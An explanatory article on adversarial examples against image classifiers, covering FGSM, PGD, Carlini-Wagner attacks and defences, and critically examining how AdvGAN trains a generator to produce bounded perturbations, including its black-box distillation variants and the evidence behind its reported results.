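# Generative adversarial networks in adversarial attacks and defences

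## Adversarial examples and generative adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks trained in competition. One produces synthetic data, usually images, and the other tries to distinguish them from real data. An adversarial example is an input that someone has made or chosen so that a classifier will mislabel it, although people would label it correctly. The adversary in a GAN is the second network, which serves to improve the first, while the adversary behind an adversarial example is an attacker who wants a classifier to fail. GANs can be used in attacks because a network that can produce images can also produce images that fool a classifier. A network that has learned what clean images look like may also help defend a classifier by removing an attacker's changes.

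### Small changes, wrong labels

The best-known adversarial example is an altered photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled the original correctly. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added a faint, static-like pattern to the photograph, changing each pixel by about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. The panda looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled the altered image a gibbon with high confidence, as Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) recount in their review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*.

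The term "adversarial examples" dates from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), in which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues altered ordinary photographs so slightly that the difference is hard to see. The classifier AlexNet labelled every altered photograph "ostrich". They also tested classifiers on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. Random noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable still left accuracy at 51%. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as strong reduced accuracy to zero, so the direction of the change mattered far more than its size.

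Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed a simple explanation for adversarial examples. Suppose a classifier computes a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, and the weights have an average magnitude of $m$. An attacker who moves every pixel by a small amount $\epsilon$, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, shifts the sum by $\epsilon m n$. Because this shift grows with the number of pixels, it can be large in an image with many pixels even though no pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$. The calculation is exact for a linear model, but applying it to deep networks relies on the hypothesis that they behave linearly enough for the same method to work. The main evidence for this hypothesis is the success of attacks that are based on it and require little computation.

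Attacks differ in their aim and in what the attacker knows about the target model, the classifier under attack. A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label, such as "gibbon", while an untargeted attack is easier because any wrong label will do. In the white-box setting, the attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute how each pixel affects the output. In the black-box setting, the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. This restriction gives limited protection because adversarial examples can transfer between models, a property called transferability. Szegedy and colleagues found that many examples made against one network also fooled networks with a different architecture or different training data. A black-box attacker can therefore train a local copy (a distilled model) on the target's outputs, attack the copy, and send the resulting examples to the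 target.

### Measuring the change

Researchers call the change added to an existing input a perturbation, and they measure its size with a norm. Write the perturbation as $\delta$, a list with one entry for each value in the image, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The two norms that matter most here are

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|.$$

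The L2 norm of a perturbation is its Euclidean size, the L∞ norm is the largest change to any one value, and the L0 norm is the number of altered pixels. The norm bound, ε, is the largest perturbation allowed in an experiment.

*VanillaBench* (2026), a study of how much ordinary accuracy models lose when they are made robust, uses the customary bounds. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, these are an L∞ norm of 8/255 or an L2 norm of 0.5. For ImageNet, a much larger collection, the bound is an L∞ norm of 4/255. The two CIFAR-10 bounds permit quite different attacks. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers in total. Changing all of them by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 limit. An attacker under the L2 limit could instead change a single number by half its range, which the L∞ limit forbids.

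Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, write out in full the definition that most of the field works with. Let $f$ be the classifier and $o$ an oracle that returns the true label, in practice the label people would give. An image $x$ is a perturbation-based adversarial example if some test image $x'$ satisfies

$$\|x - x'\| \le \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad f(x') = o(x') = o(x) \ne f(x).$$

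The image $x$ lies within ε of another image with the same true label, and the classifier labels the other image correctly but mislabels $x$.

A computer can measure the distance and run the classifier, but $o(x') = o(x)$ is a claim about human judgement, and experimenters usually assume it holds because the perturbation is small. This assumption is reasonable for the panda but gets weaker as ε grows, and the effect of a given ε can depend on the data. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy allowed each MNIST pixel to change by up to 0.25, which would be very large for a photograph, reasoning that an MNIST pixel is basically either ink or no ink and people can still read the digits. Carlini and Wagner (2016) state in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that no distance metric perfectly measures what looks similar to a person. Song and colleagues drop the distance requirement and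 require only that the classifier and a human disagree. They call the resulting inputs unrestricted adversarial examples.

### Three ways to find a perturbation

Training a classifier means adjusting its parameters $\theta$ to lower a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, a number that is large when the output for image $x$ is far from the correct label $y$. An attacker can turn this around, holding the parameters fixed and adjusting the image to raise the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced, does so in one step:

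$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which to change each pixel value to raise the loss. FGSM keeps only the sign of the gradient and moves every value by ε, the most the L∞ limit allows, in one step. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes a targeted version, in which the attacker replaces $y$ with the target label and subtracts the step instead of adding it. FGSM needs only one backward pass through the network. With ε at 0.25, it made one MNIST network misclassify 89.4% of the attacked digits.

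Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and corrects course after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

The projection $\Pi$ returns the image to the allowed region whenever a step leaves it. Under an L∞ bound, it clips each value to within ε of the original. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started the search from random points within the bound, and for a handful of images they repeated it from 100,000 starting points. The runs ended at different perturbations with very similar losses. From these experiments they conjectured, but did not prove, that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. They acknowledged that there could be isolated perturbations with much higher losses that gradient methods rarely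 find.

Carlini and Wagner changed the question. FGSM and PGD fix the size of the perturbation and look for the most damage; the Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest perturbation that does the job. In its L2 version it minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big).$$

Here $f$ is a penalty, not the classifier, and $Z(x')_i$ is the network's raw score for class $i$. The penalty stays positive while any class outscores the target class $t$, and stops falling once $t$ leads by the margin $\kappa$. The constant $c$ sets the trade-off between perturbation size and attack success, and the attack searches for the smallest $c$ that works. Carlini and Wagner used this attack to find adversarial examples for every image they tried on networks with defensive distillation, a defence that had cut the success rate of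 earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

That strength requires a lot of computation. When they compared versions of the attack, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of $c$ per image and ran 10,000 gradient steps for each, or 200,000 steps for one adversarial example (most runs got close to the optimum within the first 1,000 steps for a given $c$). PGD needs much less computation, but both attacks solve a new optimisation problem for every input and reuse nothing from previous images. Both also need gradients from the target model or a copy each time. This may not matter to an attacker with one image to alter, but an attacker who wants a hundred thousand altered images, or who will lose access to the model's parameters, has good reason to look for a method that does the optimisation only once.

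### Two kinds of defence

Adversarial training means training a classifier on attacked inputs with their correct labels. (Confusingly, people also use the phrase for the way a GAN learns, which is a different thing.) Mądry and colleagues put it as a problem with two layers,

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big],$$

in which an attack such as PGD finds a damaging perturbation and training then adjusts the parameters to withstand it. In 2017 this gave them a robust accuracy, the share of attacked inputs that the model still labels correctly, of 89% on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10. Such figures hold only against the attacks somebody has tried, and the usual test has since become harder: the public leaderboard from which *VanillaBench* takes its models scores them with AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks.

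A certified defence comes with a proof that no perturbation within a stated bound changes the prediction, whatever method the attacker uses. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, obtained one by adding random noise to the input many times and returning the class that the classifier picks most often. They certified correct predictions for 49% of ImageNet test images against perturbations with an L2 norm below 0.5, and *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) raised this to 56% by adding adversarial training. The proof does not cover larger perturbations, and the bound is small. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, a perturbation at the bound changes each colour value by about a third of one brightness level out of 255.

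### How a GAN learns

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the GAN in the same year as FGSM, and Ian Goodfellow is the first author of both papers. The generator $G$ takes a latent vector $z$, a short list of random numbers, and turns it into an image $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ takes an image and outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the image is real. The paper compares the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. Their contest is

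$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\big(1 - D(G(z))\big)\big],$$

where $x$ runs over real images. The discriminator raises this value by scoring real images near 1 and generated ones near 0. The generator can affect only the second term, and lowers it by producing images that score high.

Training alternates between the two networks. The discriminator takes one or more steps on a mixed batch of real and generated images, then the generator takes a step, using the gradient passed back through the discriminator to make its images more convincing. Early in training, the generator's images can be so poor that the discriminator rejects them with near certainty. The second term of the objective then becomes nearly flat, and training can stall. The usual remedy is to train the generator to maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead, which has the same end point but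 gives a much stronger gradient at the start.

Some short mathematics shows where the contest should end. For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator outputs

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)},$$

where $p_{\text{data}}$ and $p_g$ are the probability densities of real and generated images. Put this back into the objective, and what remains for the generator to minimise is $-\log 4$ plus twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are that equals zero only when they coincide. So the ideal generator reproduces the distribution of real images exactly, and the discriminator can do no better than answer one half every time.

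Real GANs fall short of this. The proof assumes unlimited capacity and a discriminator that reaches its optimum at every round, and *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey, still describes the available training procedures as practical methods rather than exact solvers. Goodfellow and colleagues had already warned of collapse, in which the generator maps many latent vectors to the same image and loses the variety of the data. Even a perfect GAN of this basic kind does not use labels, because its objective rewards images that resemble the data and has no term for what they show.

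Conditioning provides some of that control. Mirza and Osindero (2014), in *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets*, gave both networks a class label, so that a user could request a particular digit, such as a 7. A later variant, the auxiliary classifier GAN, adds a classifier that predicts the labels of real and generated images, and penalises the generator when its image does not match the requested label. Isola, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks*, used a whole image as the condition, training generators to take one picture and return a corresponding one.

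Many of the GANs in this field use the Wasserstein variant, whose objective is

$$\min_G \max_{D} \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[D(G(z))\big], \quad \text{with } D \text{ 1-Lipschitz}.$$

*Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) replaced the discriminator's probability with an unbounded score that cannot change faster than the image does. Training then estimates how far probability mass must move to turn the distribution of generated images into that of real ones, which gives the generator a usable gradient even when the two barely overlap. The paper limited the score's rate of change by clipping the network's weights. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) made training more stable by instead penalising gradients whose norm differs from 1.

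An attacker can train a generator to take an existing image and output a perturbation to add to it, as AdvGAN does. The heavy optimisation happens once, during training, so each new image needs only one pass through the network. An attacker can also start without an image and search the generator's latent vectors for one that produces a complete, realistic image that the target model misclassifies. A defender can run a similar search, as in Defense-GAN, for the generated image closest to a suspicious input and give the classifier that image instead, in the hope that the generator cannot reproduce the perturbation.

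## How AdvGAN produces a bounded perturbation

AdvGAN is a neural network that takes an image and returns, in a single pass, a perturbation meant to make one particular classifier mislabel the image. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, designed it to be faster than attacks that solve a new optimisation problem for every image, and to produce more natural-looking results than attacks constrained only by a pixel norm. The attacker needs the target model's parameters to train AdvGAN but not to use it afterwards. Xiao and colleagues named this setting semi-white-box.

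### One image through the networks

An attacker might want the target model $f$ to label an MNIST image $x$ of a handwritten 3 as an 8. The image is a 28 × 28 grid of grey values between 0 and 1. The generator $G$ takes the whole image as input, whereas an ordinary GAN's generator takes a latent vector. Its design follows the image-to-image networks of Isola and colleagues, and its output $G(x)$ has the same shape as the input. Each entry is an amount to add to one pixel, positive to brighten it and negative to darken it. The attacked image is the sum $x + G(x)$. The generator doesn't have to learn to draw a 3, because an output of all zeros would leave the original unchanged.

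During training, the perturbed image $x + G(x)$ goes to two other networks. The discriminator $D$ scores how much it looks like an unaltered image, and the target model classifies it. These two outputs and the size of $G(x)$ each give a loss. Training adjusts the generator's parameters $\theta$ to lower the weighted sum of the three losses, while the target model stays fixed.

For the loss that comes from the target model, $L_{\text{adv}}$, the chain rule gives

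$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{adv}}}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial L_{\text{adv}}}{\partial (x + G(x))} \cdot \frac{\partial G(x)}{\partial \theta}.$$

*PAR-AdvGAN* (2025), which describes a successor to AdvGAN, explains that the product has only two factors because $x$ is a constant, so any change in $G(x)$ changes $x + G(x)$ by the same amount. The first factor is the kind of gradient that FGSM computes. FGSM uses it only to alter one image, while AdvGAN uses it to alter the generator so that similar images will get a more damaging perturbation.

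When training ends, the attacker can discard the discriminator and no longer needs the target model. A theoretical paper, *On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack* (2023), treats the generator as an attack function that must produce a good perturbation for every image. This is harder than finding one for a single image. PGD can keep improving the perturbation for a given image, while the generator produces only one for each new image, and it may not be close to the best available.

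### The three losses

The GAN loss is close to the standard one:

$$L_{\text{GAN}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_x\big[\log\big(1 - D(x + G(x))\big)\big].$$

The discriminator is trained to distinguish real images from attacked ones, instead of from purely generated ones. Xiao and colleagues took the real images from the true class, so an attacked 3 has to resemble other 3s and not just digits in general. This encourages the generator to leave the digit recognisable, but does not guarantee that people would still label it a 3. In their experiments, they replaced the logarithmic loss with a least-squares one because it had given better results and more stable training in earlier work. The least-squares loss penalises the squared distance between a score and its intended value.

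The attack loss measures how far the target model is from giving the wrong label $t$ that the attacker wants. Any classification loss will serve in principle. Xiao and colleagues used the penalty from the Carlini-Wagner attack,

$$L_{\text{adv}} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} f(x_A)_i - f(x_A)_t,\; \kappa\Big)\Big], \qquad x_A = x + G(x),$$

where $f(x_A)_i$ is the target model's score for class $i$. Suppose the model gives the 3 a score of 9 for "3" and 2 for "8", with every other class lower. The loss is then 7. If a perturbation changes these scores to 5 and 6, the difference becomes −1 and the loss is 0, because Xiao and colleagues set $\kappa$ to 0. Training gives no credit for a wider lead.

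The sign of $\kappa$ matters to anyone who chooses a different value. Carlini and Wagner wrote the floor as $-\kappa$, so a positive $\kappa$ requires the target class to win by a margin. *Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-based Embedding* (2019), which also trains a network to produce perturbations, writes it the same way. In the AdvGAN formula as printed, a positive $\kappa$ would instead make the loss stop falling before the attack had succeeded.

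The generator receives an image but no target label, so under these formulas a targeted attack needs a separate generator for each target label. An attacker who has trained a generator to get a 3 classified as an 8 must train another to get it classified as a 5, and being able to choose any wrong label on MNIST requires ten generators. For an untargeted attack, a single generator can be trained to push the prediction away from the correct label.

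The hinge loss penalises large perturbations:

$$L_{\text{hinge}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\max\big(0,\; \|G(x)\|_2 - c\big)\big].$$

The user picks the threshold $c$. With $c = 3$, a perturbation with an L2 norm of 5 has a hinge loss of 2, and one with a norm of 2 has a hinge loss of 0. The hinge loss therefore doesn't train the generator to shrink a perturbation whose norm is already below $c$.

The full objective is

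$$\min_G \max_D \; L_{\text{adv}} + \alpha L_{\text{GAN}} + \beta L_{\text{hinge}},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the weight of realism and of size relative to the attack. The discriminator appears only in the GAN loss, so it has no influence on the other two terms except through the generator. Xiao and colleagues give the batch size (128) and the learning rate (0.001), but no values for $\alpha$, $\beta$ or $c$, which makes the balance between the losses hard to reproduce.

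### A soft limit on a different norm

*PAR-AdvGAN* says the hinge loss "effectively limits the perturbation magnitude" and keeps the attacked images imperceptibly close to the originals. *On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack* is more accurate: it says the loss "softly bounds" the L2 norm. The loss penalises norms above $c$ but does not forbid them. Take $\beta = 1$ and $c = 3$, and suppose a perturbation with a norm of 3 leaves the attack loss at 7, while one with a norm of 5 reduces it to 0. The larger perturbation adds 2 to the hinge loss and removes 7 from the attack loss, so training favours it unless it also raises the GAN loss enough to offset the gain. A larger $\beta$ makes such overshoots rarer, but no finite value rules them out for every image.

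The choice of norm is a bigger problem. Xiao and colleagues ran their MNIST tests under an L∞ limit of 0.3 and their CIFAR-10 tests under a limit of 8 on the 0–255 scale. The hinge loss measures the L2 norm, and the two can disagree completely about which perturbations are acceptable. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so with $c = 3$:

| Perturbation | L2 norm | Hinge cost | Largest change | Within the 0.3 limit? |
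|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel changed by 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | No |
| Nine pixels changed by 1.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 1.0 | No |
| 100 pixels changed by 0.3 | 3.0 | 0 | 0.3 | Yes |
| All 784 pixels changed by 0.3 | 8.4 | 5.4 | 0.3 | Yes |

Even if training could hold every perturbation to an L2 norm of $c$, no value of $c$ would reproduce the L∞ limit of 0.3 per pixel. To be sure that no pixel changes by more than 0.3, the attacker would have to set $c$ to 0.3, because the whole perturbation could fall on a single pixel. But a perturbation of that size, spread evenly over the image, changes each pixel by only about 0.011, far less than the 0.3 allowed. Setting $c$ to 8.4 would admit every perturbation that the L∞ limit admits, but it would also let the attacker turn 70 black pixels white. That is enough for a stroke 20 pixels long and three pixels wide, which could turn one digit into another.

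The loss therefore cannot have kept AdvGAN's perturbations within 0.3. Some further operation must have done so, but the paper does not describe one. The hinge loss still helps in training by discouraging the generator from producing very large perturbations, and Xiao and colleagues cite Isola and colleagues for the observation that such a term stabilises a GAN.

### Imposing a hard limit

Clipping is the simplest way to enforce an L∞ limit. *NODE-AdvGAN* (2024), which describes another successor, writes it for each pixel $i$ as

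$$\delta_i = \min\big(\max(G_i(x), -\epsilon), \epsilon\big).$$

If ε is 0.3, clipping reduces a proposed change of 0.5 to 0.3 and leaves one of −0.1 as it is. PGD uses the same projection for an L∞ limit. An L2 limit needs a different projection, which multiplies every entry by the same factor when the perturbation's norm is too large. For example, if the limit is 3 and the norm is 5, the factor is 0.6. Unlike the hinge loss, either projection enforces its limit on every image, including images that weren't in the generator's training data.

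Clipping the perturbation only after training may undo the attack, because the generator has learned to rely on changes beyond ±ε. Clipping during training avoids this mismatch, but the attack loss then cannot correct a pixel whose proposed change goes beyond ±ε. A slightly larger or smaller proposal gives the same clipped value, so the gradient for that pixel is zero. The training and test limits are usually equal, but *NODE-AdvGAN* tunes the training limit separately. The attacker clips again at test time, so the perturbation still stays within the test limit.

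A scaled tanh output builds the limit into the network. The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1, so

$$\delta = \epsilon \cdot \tanh(G(x))$$

keeps every change below ε whatever the generator produces. *Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-based Embedding* uses this form. It is smooth, so in principle every pixel keeps some gradient, although the gradient becomes tiny as the output nears the limit.

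*Robustness-via-Synthesis* (2021), which trains a generator to supply attacks for adversarial training, uses clipping instead of tanh for this reason. In its experiments, tanh drove most of the values to exactly −1 or 1, which left little variety among the perturbations. The paper starts its generator from random vectors to get many different perturbations, so this matters more there than for an attacker, who may need only one that works. Values at the limits are not necessarily a problem for an attack either, since FGSM also moves every pixel by the full ε. Clipping has flat regions too, where its gradient is exactly zero. Both methods guarantee the same bound, so it is probably best to try both.

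Public AdvGAN code supports the need for a limit separate from the hinge loss. The implementation in *Adversarial Attacks with AdvGAN and AdvRaLSGAN* (Karantonis, 2020) has one setting for the hinge constant $c$ and another for the largest change allowed to any pixel, a hard limit of the kind that clipping provides. The per-pixel limit defaults to 0.3 for MNIST, 8 out of 255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.01 for larger photographs, the same L∞ limits as in the original experiments.

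Whichever method the attacker uses, the finished image's pixel values must also stay within the valid range. If that range is 0 to 1, a pixel at 0.9 that gains 0.3 would reach 1.2, so the attacker has to clip it to 1. Clipping can only make the perturbation smaller, so it never breaks the bound.

### Does the discriminator help?

AdvGAN was not the first network trained to output perturbations. Baluja and Fischer had done the same in 2017 with a method called P-ATN, and Wiyatno and colleagues identify the discriminator as what AdvGAN adds to it. Xiao and colleagues tested the addition on MNIST by training the generator with two simpler losses and comparing the attack success rates, all with the same perturbation limit of 0.3:

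| Loss | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Attack loss + plain L2 norm (similar to Baluja and Fischer) | 86.2% |
| Attack loss + hinge loss | 91.1% |
| Attack loss + hinge loss + GAN loss (AdvGAN) | 98.3% |

A natural explanation for the improvement from 86.2% to 91.1% is that a plain L2 penalty applies to every perturbation, however small, so training pushes the generator to shrink even perturbations that are already within the limit. The hinge loss is zero below $c$, so the generator can use perturbations up to that limit without penalty.

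The further rise to 98.3% is more surprising. The discriminator has no access to the target model, and a loss term that rewards realism should, if anything, work against one that rewards misclassification. Xiao and colleagues suggest that AdvGAN may succeed more often because its images lie closer to real ones, but it is not obvious why this would make an attack stronger, since the target model classifies about 99% of real images correctly.

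There are other possible explanations. On MNIST, where most of the image is plain black, a discriminator can easily detect changes scattered over the background. It may therefore push the generator towards changes on and around the strokes, where the classifier is also more sensitive. Xiao and colleagues noticed something like this in their black-box examples, in which the perturbation partly highlighted the original digit. The extra term may also have kept individual changes small, so that the hard limit removed less of the perturbation. Or it may only have changed the balance between the losses. Xiao and colleagues do not say whether they chose new weights for each version, and a better choice of $\beta$ might have closed part of the gap without a discriminator.

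The evidence is also thin. Each loss has only one figure, with no repeated training runs to show the variation, and Wiyatno and colleagues call the comparison with the plain L2 loss a preliminary assessment. The conference version of *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (2018) gives success rates of 97.9%, 97.1% and 98.3% against three undefended MNIST classifiers. The ablation's 98.3% matches the third of these, a network that Carlini and Wagner had used, so the comparison probably rests on that one classifier. On CIFAR-10 the full method reached 94.7% against a ResNet and 99.3% against a Wide ResNet, but there is no version without the discriminator to compare these with.

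The ablation supports only the claim that, on MNIST and with the weights Xiao and colleagues used, the generator fooled the classifier more often when they trained it with a discriminator. It did not test whether the discriminator made the images more realistic, which was the stated reason for including it. Testing that would require comparing how the images look with and without the discriminator.

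### Speed, and the cost of training

Once trained, AdvGAN produces adversarial examples quickly because it only runs the generator forwards, without the backward pass through the target model that FGSM needs. Xiao and colleagues measured under 0.01 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 0.06 seconds for FGSM and more than three hours for an optimisation-based attack.

These times exclude training the generator, which Xiao and colleagues acknowledge takes extra time but do not say how much. If training took an hour, to use an illustrative figure, AdvGAN would make up that time by about the 330th image compared with the optimisation attack, which needs more than ten seconds per image. Compared with FGSM, AdvGAN saves at most 0.06 seconds per thousand images, so the attacker would need at least 60 million images to make up the hour. These image counts would be ten times higher for an attacker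 who wants all ten target labels on MNIST.

FGSM is a weak attack, though, and PGD would be a more useful comparison. The paper gives no run time for it. Each PGD step costs about as much as one run of FGSM, so 40 steps on the same hardware should take roughly 2.4 seconds per thousand images. AdvGAN would then break even at about 1.5 million images. That is within reach for somebody generating attacks on an industrial scale, and Xiao and colleagues proposed adversarial training as a use for such volumes. (The classifier changes throughout adversarial training, however, so its trainer would have to keep updating the generator as well.)

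AdvGAN's generator keeps working after the attacker loses access to the target model's parameters, as long as the model stays the same. For most attackers, this is a better reason to prefer AdvGAN over PGD than speed, which is a poor one.

### The ImageNet test and the human judges

MNIST digits are tiny, and a change of 0.3 to their pixels is easy to see. To test AdvGAN on realistic photographs, Xiao and colleagues took 100 ImageNet-compatible images from the development set of a 2017 adversarial attack competition. They attacked Inception v3, a standard image classifier, at a resolution of 299 × 299 pixels. Each image had a randomly chosen wrong class as its target, and the attack succeeded on all 100 without changing any pixel value by more than 0.01.

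Xiao and colleagues then asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, which images looked more realistic. For each pair, workers saw an original photograph and its attacked version together for two seconds, then had unlimited time to choose. Fifty workers made 500 choices, about five for each pair, and no worker made more than 20. They chose the AdvGAN image 49.4% of the time, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. The researchers conclude that the attacked images are about as realistic as the originals.

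This seems right, although the measurement is less precise than it looks. The reported uncertainty on the 49.4% is ±1.96 percentage points, but the usual 95% margin for 500 independent choices would be about 4.4 points, which gives a range from 45% to 54%. The true margin could be even wider if the same worker made several choices or several choices were about the same pair. The test could easily miss a small difference, though it rules out a large one.

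This result may be due more to the bound than to AdvGAN, since any perturbation within the 0.01 limit, including random noise, would quite likely have scored close to 50% in the same test. On a scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.01 is about two and a half brightness levels out of 255, which is smaller than the 4/255 limit now customary for ImageNet. Most people would struggle to see such a change in a detailed photograph even with unlimited time, and participants had only two seconds. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy made their altered panda look unchanged without using a discriminator.

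Xiao and colleagues did not run that control, so their study cannot separate the discriminator's effect from the bound's. A more informative test would show workers FGSM or PGD images made under the same bound, along with images from a generator trained without the discriminator. It would also use a larger bound, at which people can see the perturbations and might prefer the more natural-looking ones.

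The 100% success rate has also proved hard to reproduce. When Karantonis ran his own AdvGAN implementation on images from the same competition, Inception v3 still labelled 70% of the attacked images correctly, down from about 95% on clean ones. A 100% success rate would have reduced accuracy to zero. This is one person's project, and the fault may lie in his code or settings. He guesses that the original generator also trained on ImageNet images, or that the target was an Inception v3 trained only on the competition's images, which would be much easier to attack. The AdvGAN paper does not specify which images the generator trained on. It also does not explain how a generator that receives no target label could aim each photograph at a different random class. Under the published formulas, that would require a separate generator for nearly every image.

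## AdvGAN against black-box and defended models

An attacker who can only send images to a classifier and read its answers lacks the gradients needed to train AdvGAN's generator, so Xiao and colleagues trained the generator against a local copy of the classifier. They also tested whether AdvGAN's images still fool a model retrained to resist attacks.

### Results with and without the parameters

The semi-white-box setting still requires the target model's parameters for training, so an attacker who never obtains them needs a black-box method. Xiao and colleagues tested both approaches on five undefended networks. MNIST models A and B come from earlier work on adversarial training by Tramèr and colleagues, and model C is the network that Carlini and Wagner attacked. The two CIFAR-10 models are a 32-layer ResNet and a Wide ResNet. The first row of the table gives each network's accuracy on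 clean images, and the other rows give attack success rates.

| | MNIST A | MNIST B | MNIST C | ResNet | Wide ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 99.0% | 99.2% | 99.1% | 92.4% | 95.0% |
| Semi-white-box | 97.9% | 97.1% | 98.3% | 94.7% | 99.3% |
| Black-box, static copy | 30.7% | 66.6% | 87.3% | 10.3% | 13.3% |
| Black-box, dynamic copy | 93.4% | 90.1% | 94.0% | 78.5% | 81.8% |

The two black-box rows differ only in how the attacker trains the copy. For three of the five networks, the attack mostly works with one training method and mostly fails with the other.

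### Static distillation

The simplest way to copy a black-box model $b$ is to send it a collection of images, record its outputs, and train a local network $f$ to give the same ones:

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[H(f(x), b(x))\big].$$

Here $H$ is the cross-entropy, which is large when the copy assigns a low probability to the black box's output. Xiao and colleagues call this static distillation. Once the copy is trained, the attacker trains AdvGAN against it as if it were the target model.

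The images for this step came from outside the black box's training data, because the attacker is assumed to know nothing about that data, but they were still from the same dataset. An attacker facing a commercial classifier may have to guess what kind of images it was trained on. The paper also doesn't specify whether the black box returned a probability for every class or only a label. The formula works with either, but a label carries much less information, so copying a service that returns only labels would probably take more queries.

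A static copy can agree with the black box on almost every clean image and still poorly predict how it will label adversarial ones. Training compares the two models only on clean images, but the generator alters those images. Suppose it changes a 3 so that the copy labels it 8. The black box may also label it 8, or it may still label it 3, and nothing in the copy's training makes the first outcome more likely than the second.

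The generator makes this worse because it searches for nearby images that the copy misclassifies, rather than picking nearby images at random. An error peculiar to the copy lowers the attack loss just as much as an error that the black box shares. As the generator gets better at fooling the copy, it may increasingly exploit flaws that the black box doesn't have.

The results fit this account. Xiao and colleagues gave their copy the same architecture as model C, and the static attack was by far most successful against model C, at 87.3%. Two networks with the same design, trained on similar data, are likely to make similar mistakes on unfamiliar images. An attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture can't rely on this similarity, so the 30.7% for model A is a more realistic figure. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet already mislabelled 7.6% of clean images, so the static attack may have had almost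 no effect despite its 10.3% success rate.

### Dynamic distillation

Dynamic distillation keeps correcting the copy on the images that the generator produces. Each round $i$ has two steps:

1. Hold the previous copy $f_{i-1}$ fixed and update the generator and discriminator against it, with the same three losses as before:

$$G_i, D_i = \arg\min_G \max_D \; L_{\text{adv}}^{f_{i-1}} + \alpha L_{\text{GAN}} + \beta L_{\text{hinge}}.$$

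2. Hold the generator fixed, send its new attacked images to the black box, and retrain the copy on the answers:

$$f_i = \arg\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[H(f(x), b(x))\big] + \mathbb{E}_x\big[H(f(x + G_i(x)), b(x + G_i(x)))\big].$$

The attacked 3 that fools only the copy is still labelled "3" by the black box in step 2, and retraining makes the copy label it "3" too. In the next round that perturbation no longer lowers the attack loss, so the generator has to produce a different one. A perturbation that fools both models still works after retraining, because the black box gives the same wrong label as the copy. Over many rounds the copy becomes accurate in the region where the attack operates. The first term of the formula keeps it accurate on clean images too.

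The success rate rose from 30.7% to 93.4% on model A and from 10.3% to 78.5% on the ResNet. The gain on model C was under seven points because the static copy already worked well there. Xiao and colleagues compare rates "above 90%" on MNIST and 80% on CIFAR-10 with static rates of 30% and 10%. This comparison uses the worst static result on each dataset and rounds the ResNet's 78.5% up.

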